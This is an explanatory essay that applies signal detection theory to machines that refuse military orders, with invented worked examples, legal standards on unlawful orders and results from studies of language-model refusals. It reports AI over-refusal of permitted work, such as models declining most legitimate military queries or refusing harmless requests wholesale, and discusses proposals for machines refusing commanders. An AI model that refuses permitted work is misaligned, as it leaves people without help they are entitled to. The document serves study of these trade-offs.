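# Signal detection theory for machine refusal of military orders: thresholds, discrimination and deferral

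## Refusing orders as a detection problem

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions between two possibilities on uncertain evidence. Researchers use it to study how radiologists read mammograms, how baggage screeners look for weapons and how people hear faint tones. A machine that can refuse military orders faces the same kind of decision. It ought to carry out some orders and refuse others, but its evidence about which is which is imperfect, so it can wrongly obey or wrongly refuse. The theory describes how the rate of one error falls as the rate of the other rises. It also measures how readily the machine refuses separately from how well it tells the two kinds of order apart, which a single accuracy figure cannot do.

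Suppose an armed drone has software that can refuse orders, and a commander orders it to destroy a two-storey building beside a naval base. The target record lists the building as part of the base. The drone's camera shows a fence between the building and the base, and painted markings on the ground that could belong to a playground or a vehicle park.

The order is imaginary, but the circumstances are close to real ones. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. According to the law and security journal Just Security, the US Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target when the site was still part of an adjacent Revolutionary Guards naval base. Satellite images later confirmed that the school had become separate from the base between 2013 and 2016, with a fence, bright paint and playgrounds. A preliminary US military inquiry concluded that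 American forces were probably responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account, from three sources, that officials apparently passed over alerts in the Pentagon's own targeting software to save time.

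An order like the one to the drone can have four outcomes. The words in quotation marks are the standard terms of signal detection theory.

| | The machine carries out the order | The machine refuses the order |
|---|---|---|
| **It should carry out the order** (the building is a barracks) | Rightful compliance, a "correct rejection" | Wrongful refusal, a "false alarm" |
| **It should refuse the order** (the building is a school) | Wrongful compliance, a "miss" | Rightful refusal, a "hit" |

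The "signal" is whatever makes an order wrong, and the machine reports a signal by refusing. A miss is therefore a wrong order that the machine carries out, even if the bomb lands exactly where the commander aimed it. A standard outside the machine determines whether an order is wrong, and the legal tests for an unlawful order supply much of that standard.

### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear planners have faced a similar pair of errors for decades. The political scientist Peter Feaver described this as the always/never dilemma in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017), his testimony to a US Senate committee. For deterrence, planners need high assurance that the weapons will work whenever the proper authority orders their use, even after a devastating first strike, and for safety they need equally high assurance that nobody will ever set one off by accident or without authority. Measures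 that serve one goal can undermine the other. For example, giving lower-ranking commanders advance permission to fire reduces what an enemy gains by destroying the leadership, but it also makes it more likely that someone confused in battle will fire without cause. Feaver argues that no single optimal solution exists and that governments have to keep adjusting the balance as technology and adversaries change.

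Many of the safeguards on the "never" side check where an order came from. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, describe authentication codes, which prove that the person giving an instruction is entitled to give it, and the two-person rule, under which at least two people must agree on a step involving a nuclear weapon. Checking a code gives a definite answer, but whether the crew ought to obey an authentic order is much less clear, and in the nuclear chain of command people have to judge it. Lewis and Tertrais mention a US submarine captain who indicated that he would insist on confirmation and a justification if he received a launch order in peacetime. They do not put much weight on this. Given military discipline, they expect crews to follow a launch order in the vast majority of cases, and possibly even an irrational one during a crisis.

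When the machine itself judges the order, "properly ordered" covers the order's content as well as its origin. An authentication code cannot settle whether the content is proper, and the drone's evidence about the building comes in degrees. Readiness to refuse also becomes a setting. Submarine captains may differ widely in how suspicious they are, and nobody sets this in advance, whereas an engineer sets how much evidence the drone's software needs before it refuses, and every copy of the software has the same setting. Much of Feaver's dilemma, which was always partly a matter of temperament and training, therefore becomes a matter of choosing that number.

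A separate question is how much power this gives the machine over people. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, imagine a drone that does what the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson did at My Lai in 1968, when he landed between American soldiers and the villagers they were killing and challenged the lieutenant in command. They sort military AI into tools, coaches and enforcers. A coach weighs goals and gives advice that soldiers can ignore, while an enforcer leaves them no such freedom. If CNN's sources are right, officials could ignore the alerts in the Pentagon's targeting software, as they could a coach's advice. A drone that refuses to carry out a strike does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Others can still bomb the building, but the commander cannot make this drone do it, and to that extent it is closer to an enforcer.

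### Where the theory came from

Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, trace the vocabulary of hits, misses and false alarms to the Second World War and to problems such as whether to drop a bomb or a depth charge on a possible enemy submarine. The mathematics followed in the early 1950s at MIT and the University of Michigan. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, considered an observer who watches a varying voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it came from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. They derived the best possible receiver for making this decision in several cases.

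Peterson and Birdsall worked in Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. According to Acoustics Today (2021), their colleague Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied the idea to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli produce sensations. In *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (1954), Tanner and Swets treated spotting a faint light as a decision. They also reported two experiments in *The human use of information* (1954), in which human observers tended towards behaviour that maximises expected gain. David Green and John Swets set out the whole theory in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, which is still a standard reference.

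The psychologists gave up the older notion of a fixed sensory threshold, a level of stimulation below which a person does not notice. They replaced it with a cut-off that the observer chooses based on how serious each kind of error is and how often signals occur. The theory suits a refusing machine because it treats reluctance to say "yes" as a policy, which someone can change without affecting how well the observer tells signals from noise.

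### The model, step by step

A detection problem first needs a score. In the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy describes being out on a foggy night and noticing a sound like footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume. These combine into one number, the strength of the evidence that somebody is there. For the drone, the score is the strength of the evidence against the order. The fence and the markings on the ground raise it, and a recent and detailed target record lowers it. The choice of inputs matters a great deal. If the target record had been the only input, the Minab building would have scored low, and the score would not have shown whether the record was right or ten years out of date.

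Scores vary within each kind of order. For example, some barracks have playgrounds for families, and some schools are under cloud when the drone passes over. Scores for orders the machine should carry out scatter around a low average, and scores for orders it should refuse scatter around a higher one. The standard model assumes that both sets of scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation, a measure of spread. The two curves overlap. Scores are measured in standard deviations, with zero at the average for orders the machine should carry out. The machine's discrimination, written d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages.

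Then comes the threshold, k. The machine refuses every order whose score is above k and carries out the rest. Two shares follow from it:

- The hit rate H is the share of orders it should refuse that it does refuse. On the graph it is the area under the right-hand curve that lies above k.
- The false-refusal rate FA is the share of orders it should carry out that it refuses, the area under the left-hand curve above k.

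These two numbers determine the whole table of outcomes, since the rate of wrongful compliance is 1 − H and the rate of rightful compliance is 1 − FA. Lowering k raises both H and FA, so moving the threshold cannot make the machine refuse more bad orders and fewer good ones.

An evaluator who tests a machine from outside sees H and FA, and uses the function z to work back to d' and the threshold. z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share p of the area under the bell curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

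The area of the left-hand curve above k is FA, which means that z(FA) = −k. The right-hand curve is the same shape moved along by d', so z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting the first from the second removes the threshold altogether:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

The position of the threshold needs a reference point, and the usual one is halfway between the two averages, at d'/2. The criterion c is the distance of k from there:

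c = k − d'/2 = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

When c is zero, the machine makes both errors at the same rate. A negative c puts the threshold to the left of the midpoint, so the machine refuses readily. If c is positive, it needs stronger evidence before it refuses. The article on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science omits the minus sign in front of the bracket, which contradicts its own worked example. Anyone who used that version of the formula would mistake a machine that refuses readily for one that needs stronger evidence.

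The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H on the vertical axis against FA on the horizontal axis as the threshold varies. Each threshold gives one point, the machine's operating point. As the threshold falls from very high to very low, the point moves from the bottom left corner, where the machine obeys every order, to the top right, where it refuses every order. When d' = 0, the curve is the straight diagonal, on which the machine refuses good and bad orders at the same rate. As d' grows, the curve bows towards the top left corner, where a perfect machine would be. Ashby and Wenger give a proof that the area under the curve is the probability that, given one order of each kind picked at random, the machine assigns the higher score to the one it should refuse.

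Feaver told the Senate that safeguards on one side of the always/never dilemma can compromise the other. On an ROC graph, that trade-off is a move along a curve. He also said that earlier leaders had found improvements that did not make the dilemma worse, and these correspond to a move to a higher curve.

### Two machines with the same accuracy

Suppose evaluators test two machines on 100 orders that a machine should refuse and 100 that it should carry out. The figures here are invented for illustration. Machine A refuses 95 of the bad orders and 20 of the good ones, so H = 0.95 and FA = 0.20. Machine B refuses 80 of the bad orders and 5 of the good ones, so H = 0.80 and FA = 0.05.

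Machine A gets 95 + 80 = 175 orders right out of 200. Machine B gets 80 + 95 = 175. Both are 87.5% accurate, and a buyer who saw only that figure would have no reason to prefer one to the other. The z values are z(0.95) = 1.645, z(0.80) = 0.842, z(0.20) = −0.842 and z(0.05) = −1.645, which give:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful compliances per 100 bad orders | 5 | 20 |
| Wrongful refusals per 100 good orders | 20 | 5 |
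| Accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| d' = z(H) − z(FA) | 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 | 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49 |
| c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)] | −½ (1.645 − 0.842) = −0.40 | −½ (0.842 − 1.645) = +0.40 |

Machines A and B discriminate equally well but trade off their errors differently. B carries out four times as many orders it should refuse, such as bombing a school, and A refuses four times as many orders it should carry out, such as bombing a barracks. If the model is right, an engineer could turn A into B by raising A's threshold from 0.84 to 1.64 and changing nothing else.

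Here are some other operating points open to a machine with the same discrimination:

| Threshold k | Criterion c | H | FA | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | −1.08 | 0.99 | 0.44 | |
| 0.84 | −0.40 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Machine A |
| 1.24 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 | |
| 1.64 | +0.40 | 0.80 | 0.05 | Machine B |
| 2.33 | +1.08 | 0.56 | 0.01 | |

Even with a respectable d' of 2.49 (an area under the curve of about 0.96), the machine makes many errors at both ends of the table. To catch 99% of the bad orders, it has to refuse 44% of the good ones. If the army tolerates wrongful refusal of only one in a hundred good orders, the machine will carry out nearly half of the orders it should refuse.

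The ratio of the two bell curves' heights at a given score shows how much more likely that score is among orders of one kind than among orders of the other. A starts refusing at a score that is still about 2.7 times more likely among orders it should carry out, while B keeps obeying until the score is 2.7 times more likely among orders it should refuse. Either policy could be reasonable, because the best threshold depends on how harmful each type of error is and how common bad orders are, and d' and c measure neither.

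The two machines tie in accuracy because the evaluators used equal numbers of each kind of order. If only one order in a hundred were bad, B would be about 95% accurate and A about 80%, though neither machine had changed. Accuracy can also differ between two observers who discriminate equally well. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two people taking a memory test for faces, half of them seen before and half new. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. The other scores 98% and 50%. Both have a d' of about 2, so they tell old faces from new about equally well, but their accuracies are 84% and 74% because the second person says "yes" more often.

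Real language models also show this pattern. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell when a request calls for a software tool. Two of them, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. That study counts acting as "yes", so a positive c means a model is biased against acting. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats unsafe requests as the signal and explicit refusal as "yes", so a positive c means a model is biased against refusing. This second convention suits orders. Comparing criteria across studies requires first checking which response each study counts as "yes".

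### What the model takes for granted

The claim that A and B discriminate equally well rests on assumptions that the test could not check. A single test yields two numbers, H and FA, and the model has two unknowns, d' and the threshold. As Ashby and Wenger point out, the model therefore fits any such pair perfectly, leaving no data to test it. Evaluators would need to run the same machine at several thresholds and see whether the resulting pairs of H and FA fall on the curve the model predicts.

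One assumption is that all the evidence can be combined into one score. An order can be suspect because the building looks like a school, or because the officer who sent it had no authority over that area, and it is unclear whether these belong on one scale. With two scales, the evidence fills a plane. A single threshold is only one way to divide that plane into "yes" and "no" regions, and Ashby and Wenger note that there are infinitely many.

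Another assumption is that the curves are normal and have equal spread, and the verdict on A and B depends on it. Suppose that bad orders are more varied than good ones, which seems plausible, and that their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 where good orders have 1. The same test results then put the average bad order 3.3 units above the average good one for machine A and only 2.9 for machine B, so A would be the better discriminator after all. Ashby and Wenger add that d' in its usual sense is undefined when the spreads differ, and that many ROC curves from real experiments have a lopsided shape that the equal-spread model cannot produce. The area under the ROC curve does not depend on this assumption, though estimating it properly takes more than one operating point.

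The model also assumes that moving the threshold does not shift the two distributions and that orders in the field resemble those in the test. Studies of human observers support the first assumption. Ashby and Wenger report that, across thousands of applications, changing the rewards for each answer has mostly moved the criterion and left d' alone, while changing the strength of the signal has mostly done the reverse. But a faint light in a laboratory does not react to the observer, whereas a commander whose order the drone has refused can reword it, leave out the detail about the fence and send it again. The score may then drop although the building is the same.

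## Deciding which orders the machine should refuse

Machine A wrongly refused 20 of the 100 good orders in its test. That count depends on which orders the evaluators call good, and they could defend at least three definitions. Under the narrowest, the machine should refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, which any ordinary person would recognise as criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Under a broader one, it should refuse every order that is unlawful when the commander gives it, even if only a lawyer would notice. Under the broadest, it should also refuse orders that were lawful when the commander gave them but have since become unlawful to carry out, such as an order to attack a barracks that soldiers have left and refugees have moved into.

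Suppose the evaluators used the broadest definition (the figures are again invented for illustration). Of the 100 bad orders, 40 were manifestly unlawful, 30 were unlawful from the start in some less obvious way, and 30 became unlawful before execution. Machine A refused 39, 28 and 28 of them, which makes 95. Now the evaluators sort the same 200 orders again under each definition and leave the machine's decisions as they were:

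| What the machine should refuse | Bad orders | H | Good orders | FA | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestly unlawful orders only | 40 | 39/40 = 0.975 | 160 | 76/160 = 0.475 | 2.02 |
| All orders unlawful when given | 70 | 67/70 = 0.957 | 130 | 48/130 = 0.369 | 2.05 |
| Those, plus orders unlawful by the time of execution | 100 | 95/100 = 0.95 | 100 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 2.49 |

The narrowest definition makes the machine look nearly useless because it counts many illegal orders as ones the machine should carry out. Under this definition the machine wrongly refuses 76 orders, nearly half of those it should carry out, but 56 of the 76 are illegal to carry out. The definition also lowers d', because many of the orders it counts as good have high scores.

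### The soldier's standard

Military law presumes that orders are lawful. Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, a subordinate may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful and disobeys it at their own peril, unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Walker-Munro's *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* describes a similar presumption in Australia. It covers orders that are not clearly illegal and fall within the superior's professional competence, so it does not cover an officer's order to walk his wife's dog. A soldier who finds an order ambiguous must ask for clarification and, if none comes, act within the law of armed conflict.

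The best-known account of when the presumption no longer holds comes from an Israeli military court. On 29 October 1956, border police at the village of Kafr Qasim shot dead nearly fifty Arab citizens of Israel, many returning from work and unaware of a new curfew. The policemen pleaded that they had followed orders. Judge Benjamin Halevy rejected that defence in 1958, writing that a manifestly unlawful order has a warning flying over it like a black flag. He distinguished such orders from those whose illegality is hidden or half-hidden, or that only legal experts can detect.

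Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, has a similar test. Someone who commits a crime under orders is responsible for it unless three conditions hold: they were legally obliged to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence mostly concerns war crimes.

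After an order is given, an attacker has a separate duty under article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection. The same applies if the attacker can expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but customary law contains a similar duty.

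The phrase "becomes apparent" makes the duty depend on what the attacker learns. The duty can therefore apply even if nothing has changed since the order, as at Minab, where the target record was years out of date. A commander who reasonably trusted such a record might have given a lawful order, although Human Rights Watch's view of outdated intelligence would make it unlawful from the start. Whether or not the order was lawful when given, the attack has to stop once the drone's camera shows a school. The broadest definition therefore has to include orders based on old mistakes as well as orders made wrong by later events.

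Evaluators should label orders by what they themselves know about the target, not by what was apparent to the machine. Otherwise, a drone without a camera could never be marked wrong for complying, because nothing would be apparent to it. Proportionality needs more care, because the legal test depends on what harm the attacker could have expected beforehand, and the number of people who actually died does not establish that.

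National rules also classify the same order differently. Grimal and Pollard compare these rules in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*. They find that the United States and Britain have among the narrowest grounds for refusal, since a soldier there only has to separate lawful orders from unlawful ones. A German soldier may also refuse an order that violates human dignity or is of no use for service. Two cases from the Iraq war illustrate the difference. In 2006 a US lieutenant, Ehren Watada, refused to deploy because he thought the war illegal. He failed to persuade a court and left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. In 2005 a German court acquitted a major who had refused to work on a NATO software project that might have supported the same war. The court acquitted him because German law protects freedom of conscience.

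### Is "manifestly unlawful" a threshold?

In signal detection terms, the manifest standard looks like a high threshold. The soldier obeys unless the evidence against the order is overwhelming, so he rarely refuses wrongly but carries out many unlawful orders. Even machine A would carry out 44% of bad orders with a threshold that made it refuse only 1% of good ones. A frightened soldier with little legal training would do worse. If his d' were 1.5, he would carry out about 80% of bad orders at the same false-refusal rate. An army might accept this if it thought widespread second-guessing of orders would be more dangerous.

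But article 33 is a rule about punishment. It sets out when a court should excuse the person who obeyed, but the order remains unlawful and the commander who gave it may still be guilty. If the manifest standard only limits liability, then carrying out a subtly illegal order is still wrongful compliance, even though it goes unpunished. In that case, the standard would also have little bearing on a machine, which cannot be imprisoned.

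Alternatively, the standard might define the class of orders to refuse. The Red Cross's statement of customary law, which Grimal and Pollard quote, gives every combatant a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. If that is the whole duty, a soldier who obeys an order that is unlawful but not obviously so has made no error. British doctrine does not fit this reading well, since its instruction to personnel not to obey unlawful commands omits "manifestly".

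Suppose a military lawyer receives an order that is illegal for a technical reason, and she notices. If soldiers had to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, she could obey it. But because she knew the order was illegal, she would have no defence under article 33, or under American or Australian law. People who are better at recognising illegality are therefore expected to refuse more orders, which is also what happens when discrimination improves and the threshold stays strict. The operating-point reading thus describes part of how the standard works, although no legislator chose a false-refusal rate.

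A machine with a legal database and time to consult it is in the same position as the lawyer. If a designer made it refuse only the orders that an ordinary soldier would recognise as criminal, it would carry out other orders that its own software had identified as illegal, and a human who did that would have no defence. If the designer instead copied the soldier's level of certainty, the machine would refuse many more orders. It seems better to define the orders it should refuse as those that are unlawful at the time of execution, to record separately which are manifestly unlawful so that evaluators can see whether the machine misses any of those, and to choose the threshold by weighing the consequences of each kind of error.

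### Carrying the duty over to a machine

Grimal and Pollard argue that a machine should refuse more orders than a soldier has to. As they see it, the soldier's duty is narrow because most soldiers are not lawyers. Soldiers may also hesitate to disobey for fear of a court martial or of looking like cowards. A machine has neither problem, so it should operate as though it were a military lawyer. Under their proposed test, the machine first authenticates the order. It then checks whether the target is military, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken all practicable precautions, repeating these checks until the attack is over. Finally, it compares the order with the rest of the applicable law and with national rules of engagement.

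The machine can refuse an order that fails any check in one of three ways. It can tell the commander about the problem and allow a similar order, reject the order outright but allow similar ones, or block similar orders as well. For a nuclear launch, the recommended refusal is the mildest, which would serve as a caution and leave the decision with humans.

This goes beyond all three definitions in the table, because the machine would also refuse some lawful orders, such as one that breaks the rules of engagement or that a commander gives out of revenge. The proposal is also rather optimistic about wrongful refusals. Grimal and Pollard compare it to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which they call "nothing but a positive" for overriding human error, though they mention in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet. Errors also accumulate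 over a chain of checks. If each of the five checks wrongly failed 5% of good orders, independently of the others, the machine would refuse about 23% of them.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) consider government more generally. They worry about "AI henchmen", loyal agents that break the law whenever doing so helps their principal and they expect to get away with it. Human officials hold back partly because they fear prison, but an AI agent has no such fear. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to require developers to build agents that refuse illegal actions, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They mainly have in mind agents that work through computers, but they mention that such agents might operate remote-controlled military drones.

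They extend the duty beyond manifestly illegal actions but are unsure which laws an agent should have to follow. They think core criminal and constitutional law matters much more than niche rules. They also consider letting an agent sometimes act when it judges that the action may be illegal, which would set the threshold for refusal above the slightest suspicion of illegality.

Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes law-following AI systems as refusing both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. Evaluators need to distinguish the two. A drone ordered to destroy a barracks has still obeyed if it uses a smaller bomb to spare the houses next door, and counting its rejection of a larger one as a refusal would distort the error rates. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) raises the harder problem that a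 machine following the letter of the law may find a technically permitted route to the result the law was meant to prevent. To follow the spirit of the law instead, the machine has to work out what the law is for, which brings back the moral judgements that the proposal hoped to avoid.

Which refusals count as correct also depends on who decides what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a machine should refuse to follow an interpretation that the US president has issued for the executive branch. Grimal and Pollard discuss a real example, the attempt under George W. Bush to narrow the definition of torture. They would let military manuals add detail to treaties but never weaken them. If evaluators followed the government's interpretation instead, a memo could lead them to count a machine's refusal to torture a prisoner as a false alarm rather than a hit.

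In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could obey the law of war at least as well as people do, but worry that such weapons might use all the force the law allows. The law permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them, and soldiers sometimes hold back. One of their examples, taken from the philosopher Michael Walzer, is George Orwell's decision in the Spanish Civil War not to shoot an enemy running along a trench holding up his trousers.

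Shooting that man would have been lawful, so all three definitions would count a machine's refusal to shoot him as wrongful. But Orwell was deciding for himself, whereas when a drone is ordered to attack a particular target, the commander has already decided not to spare it. Designers who also want the machine to show mercy would need a further class for lawful orders that a humane soldier would decline, and no treaty provides labels for that class. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a machine that imitated human restraint would weaken their argument, and that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh it. Their deeper objection, about the loss of human agency, would remain.

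### When lawyers disagree

Suppose the building beside the naval base really is a barracks, but a block of flats stands next door. Everyone expects the strike to kill thirty soldiers and six civilians. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether six civilian deaths are "excessive" even if they had all the facts, because the Protocol does not say how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify.

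The Lawfare proceedings list established ways to resolve disputes among law's advantages over morality. Many laws have this advantage, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that some rules binding the executive are unlikely ever to come before a court. Many targeting decisions are probably also unlikely to reach one. An evaluator usually has to ask lawyers to label orders as lawful or unlawful, and their disagreements limit how well any machine can score.

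Take a perfect machine, and test it on equal numbers of good and bad orders. The labels come from one lawyer, who mislabels one order in ten of each kind. Out of every 100 orders that the lawyer marks "refuse", ten are really good, and the machine rightly carries them out. The same happens in reverse with the other pile. The measured rates are H = 0.90 and FA = 0.10, so d' comes out at 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, when it should be infinite. The ceiling falls quickly as the labels get worse:

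| Orders the lawyer mislabels | How often two such lawyers would disagree | Measured d' of a perfect machine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 3.29 |
| 10% | 18% | 2.56 |
| 20% | 32% | 1.68 |

The middle column assumes that the two lawyers make their mistakes independently. Machine A's d' of 2.49 would be nearly as high as the 10% row allows. If 2.49 were its true d', labels of that quality would lower the measured figure to about 1.75. A machine could exceed the ceiling only by learning the lawyer's mistakes, so there is reason to be suspicious of very high scores on benchmarks built from such labels.

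This problem gets much worse when bad orders are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 orders are bad. The lawyer correctly marks 90 of them "refuse", but also wrongly marks 990 of the 9,900 good orders "refuse". A perfect machine would refuse only 90 of the 1,080 orders marked "refuse", so its hit rate would appear to be 8%.

Asking more lawyers helps if their mistakes are independent. With three lawyers who each mislabel one order in ten, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the ceiling rises to 3.82. But lawyers who trained on the same manual will tend to share mistakes, and a majority vote can't find the right answer if there isn't one. Some disagreements also come from different criteria rather than mistakes. Two lawyers may see the same strengths and weaknesses in an order, but one may set a lower bar for calling it unlawful.

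Evaluators can record the votes of a panel in several ways. Here are three orders and ten lawyers, also invented:

| Order | Lawyers who would refuse | Majority label | Graded label | With a "contested" class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb a school in use | 10 | Refuse | 1.0 | Refuse |
| Bomb the barracks beside the flats | 6 | Refuse | 0.6 | Contested |
| Bomb an isolated ammunition store | 0 | Carry out | 0.0 | Carry out |

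Majority labels are simple and give every order a place in the table of outcomes. Under them, however, bombing the barracks counts as the same error as bombing the school, even though it would count as correct if two lawyers changed their minds. Graded labels record the share of lawyers who would refuse each order, so evaluators can check whether the machine's scores rise with that share. A grade of 0.6 means that 60% of the lawyers would refuse. It is easy to misread as a 60% chance that the order is unlawful, and a panel from another country might produce a different grade.

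A contested class lets the evaluators include the barracks case without treating it as having an agreed answer. They calculate H and FA from the clear cases and report separately what the machine does with the contested ones. They can make a machine look better by calling every difficult order contested, so they need to fix the required level of agreement before the test and publish the size of the class. This seems the best of the three methods for judging a refusing machine, provided the evaluators also keep the votes. The contested class also identifies orders that might need to go to a human.

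### Whether lawfulness fits on a scale

Some lawyers would object to applying signal detection theory to orders, because detecting a faint light is a question of evidence, while lawfulness is a judgement. In the case of the barracks and the flats, there is already enough evidence about the building, and more would not settle whether six deaths are too many.

A threshold requires only a ranking of orders from least to most objectionable, not a measure of how objectionable each one is. If the scores of three orders change from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 10 and 1,000, and the threshold moves with them, the machine still refuses the same orders and the ROC curve keeps its shape. Lawyers often rank cases, for instance when they say that one attack was more clearly disproportionate than another. A ranking can also include absolute prohibitions, for example by placing all orders to torture at the top.

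Even if attacks can be ranked, there may be no way to rescale the scores to produce the equal bell curves that d' assumes. A ranking also does not require believing that a life is worth a set amount of military advantage, so it does not support Grimal and Pollard's stronger view that people and objects can ultimately have numerical values that a machine can use in its proportionality assessments.

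Sometimes even a ranking is hard to defend. A lawyer may reasonably decline to say whether an order given on doubtful authority is worse than one that endangers a hospital. Software that gives each order a single score will rank them anyway, using a weighting that its designers chose, perhaps without realizing it.

The ranking may also depend on what else the commander could do. Article 57(3) of the Protocol requires an attacker who can choose between targets offering a similar military advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. So an order to bomb a bridge may be lawful, but not if bombing another bridge would bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians. The machine can still rank such orders if its inputs include the alternatives, but a drone's inputs often won't.

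Designers can turn a legal judgement into a score by using the probability that a court would find an order unlawful. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent act on its prediction of how a court would decide, but add that it must not count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. For rules that courts never apply, the verdict would be hypothetical, and designers might have to use the votes of a panel of lawyers instead.

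A single score can hide whether the doubt is about the facts or about how the law applies to them. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a building is a school, and everyone agrees that bombing it would be illegal if it is. In another case, six out of ten lawyers would refuse an order to bomb a barracks beside a block of flats. Both orders could score 0.6, but another pass with a drone's camera might settle the first case and would not settle the second.

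## Measuring both kinds of error

Suppose a manufacturer reports that its machine refused 95 of 100 unlawful orders. Machine A did, but it also refused 20 of 100 lawful orders, which gives it a d' of 2.49. The same report would fit a much better machine that refused only 1 of 100 lawful orders (d' = 3.97), or a useless one that refused 95 of 100 (d' = 0). On an ROC graph, a hit rate alone places the operating point somewhere on a horizontal line, and a false-refusal rate alone places it somewhere on a vertical line. To find the point, evaluators need both rates from the same machine at the same settings.

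Results from real models show how much counting only one kind of error can miss. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four small language models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. The last two columns below show d' and c, calculated from their counts.

| Model | Refused, of 100 harmful | Refused, of 100 harmless | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
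| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 2.64 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 2.69 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 2.63 | −0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 2.02 | +1.32 |

Mistral-7B refuses far fewer harmful requests than the other models, mostly because its threshold is high, though it also discriminates less well. If the equal-spread model holds, lowering the threshold until Mistral-7B refused 10 harmless requests, as Llama does, would raise the number of harmful requests it refuses from 38 to about 77.

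The opposite mistake is also possible. When the requests came in an unusual text format, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99 of the harmful requests and 99 of the harmless ones. On a test with only harmful requests, this would have looked like an improvement on 92.

### Three military studies

Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, measured something close to a hit rate. They wrote 322 prompts that break rules of customary humanitarian law, such as a request for ways to disguise soldiers as civilians, and gave them to eight language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all 322. Mistral Large refused the fewest, 286 (88.8%), and the other six refused between 300 and 319. Three language models classified each reply as a refusal or not, by majority vote.

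For some rules the paper also prints a lawful counterpart, such as a question about how troops can distinguish themselves from civilians, but the results do not include refusal rates for these. The discussion does report that a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) raised the share of benign prompts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered from 65.53% to 94.41%. Mavi and colleagues do not identify these prompts, and the sentence comes just after a passage about someone else's benchmark. However, both percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 322 (211 and 304), which suggests that the prompts are connected to this study. If they were the lawful counterparts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a perfect hit rate, failed to answer about a third of them without the system prompt.

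*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measures the other error, refusing legitimate requests. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models and so has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models refuse too much. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 legitimate queries of a kind soldiers commonly have. Among 31 publicly available models, refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The researchers also modified one of their company's models, which raised the share of queries it answered from 3.0% to 69.5%, but they did not test whether it would refuse unlawful orders.

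In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) found hardly any refusals when they tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations. Most of the models refused none, and Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most, nine (1.7%). One question concerns an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions.

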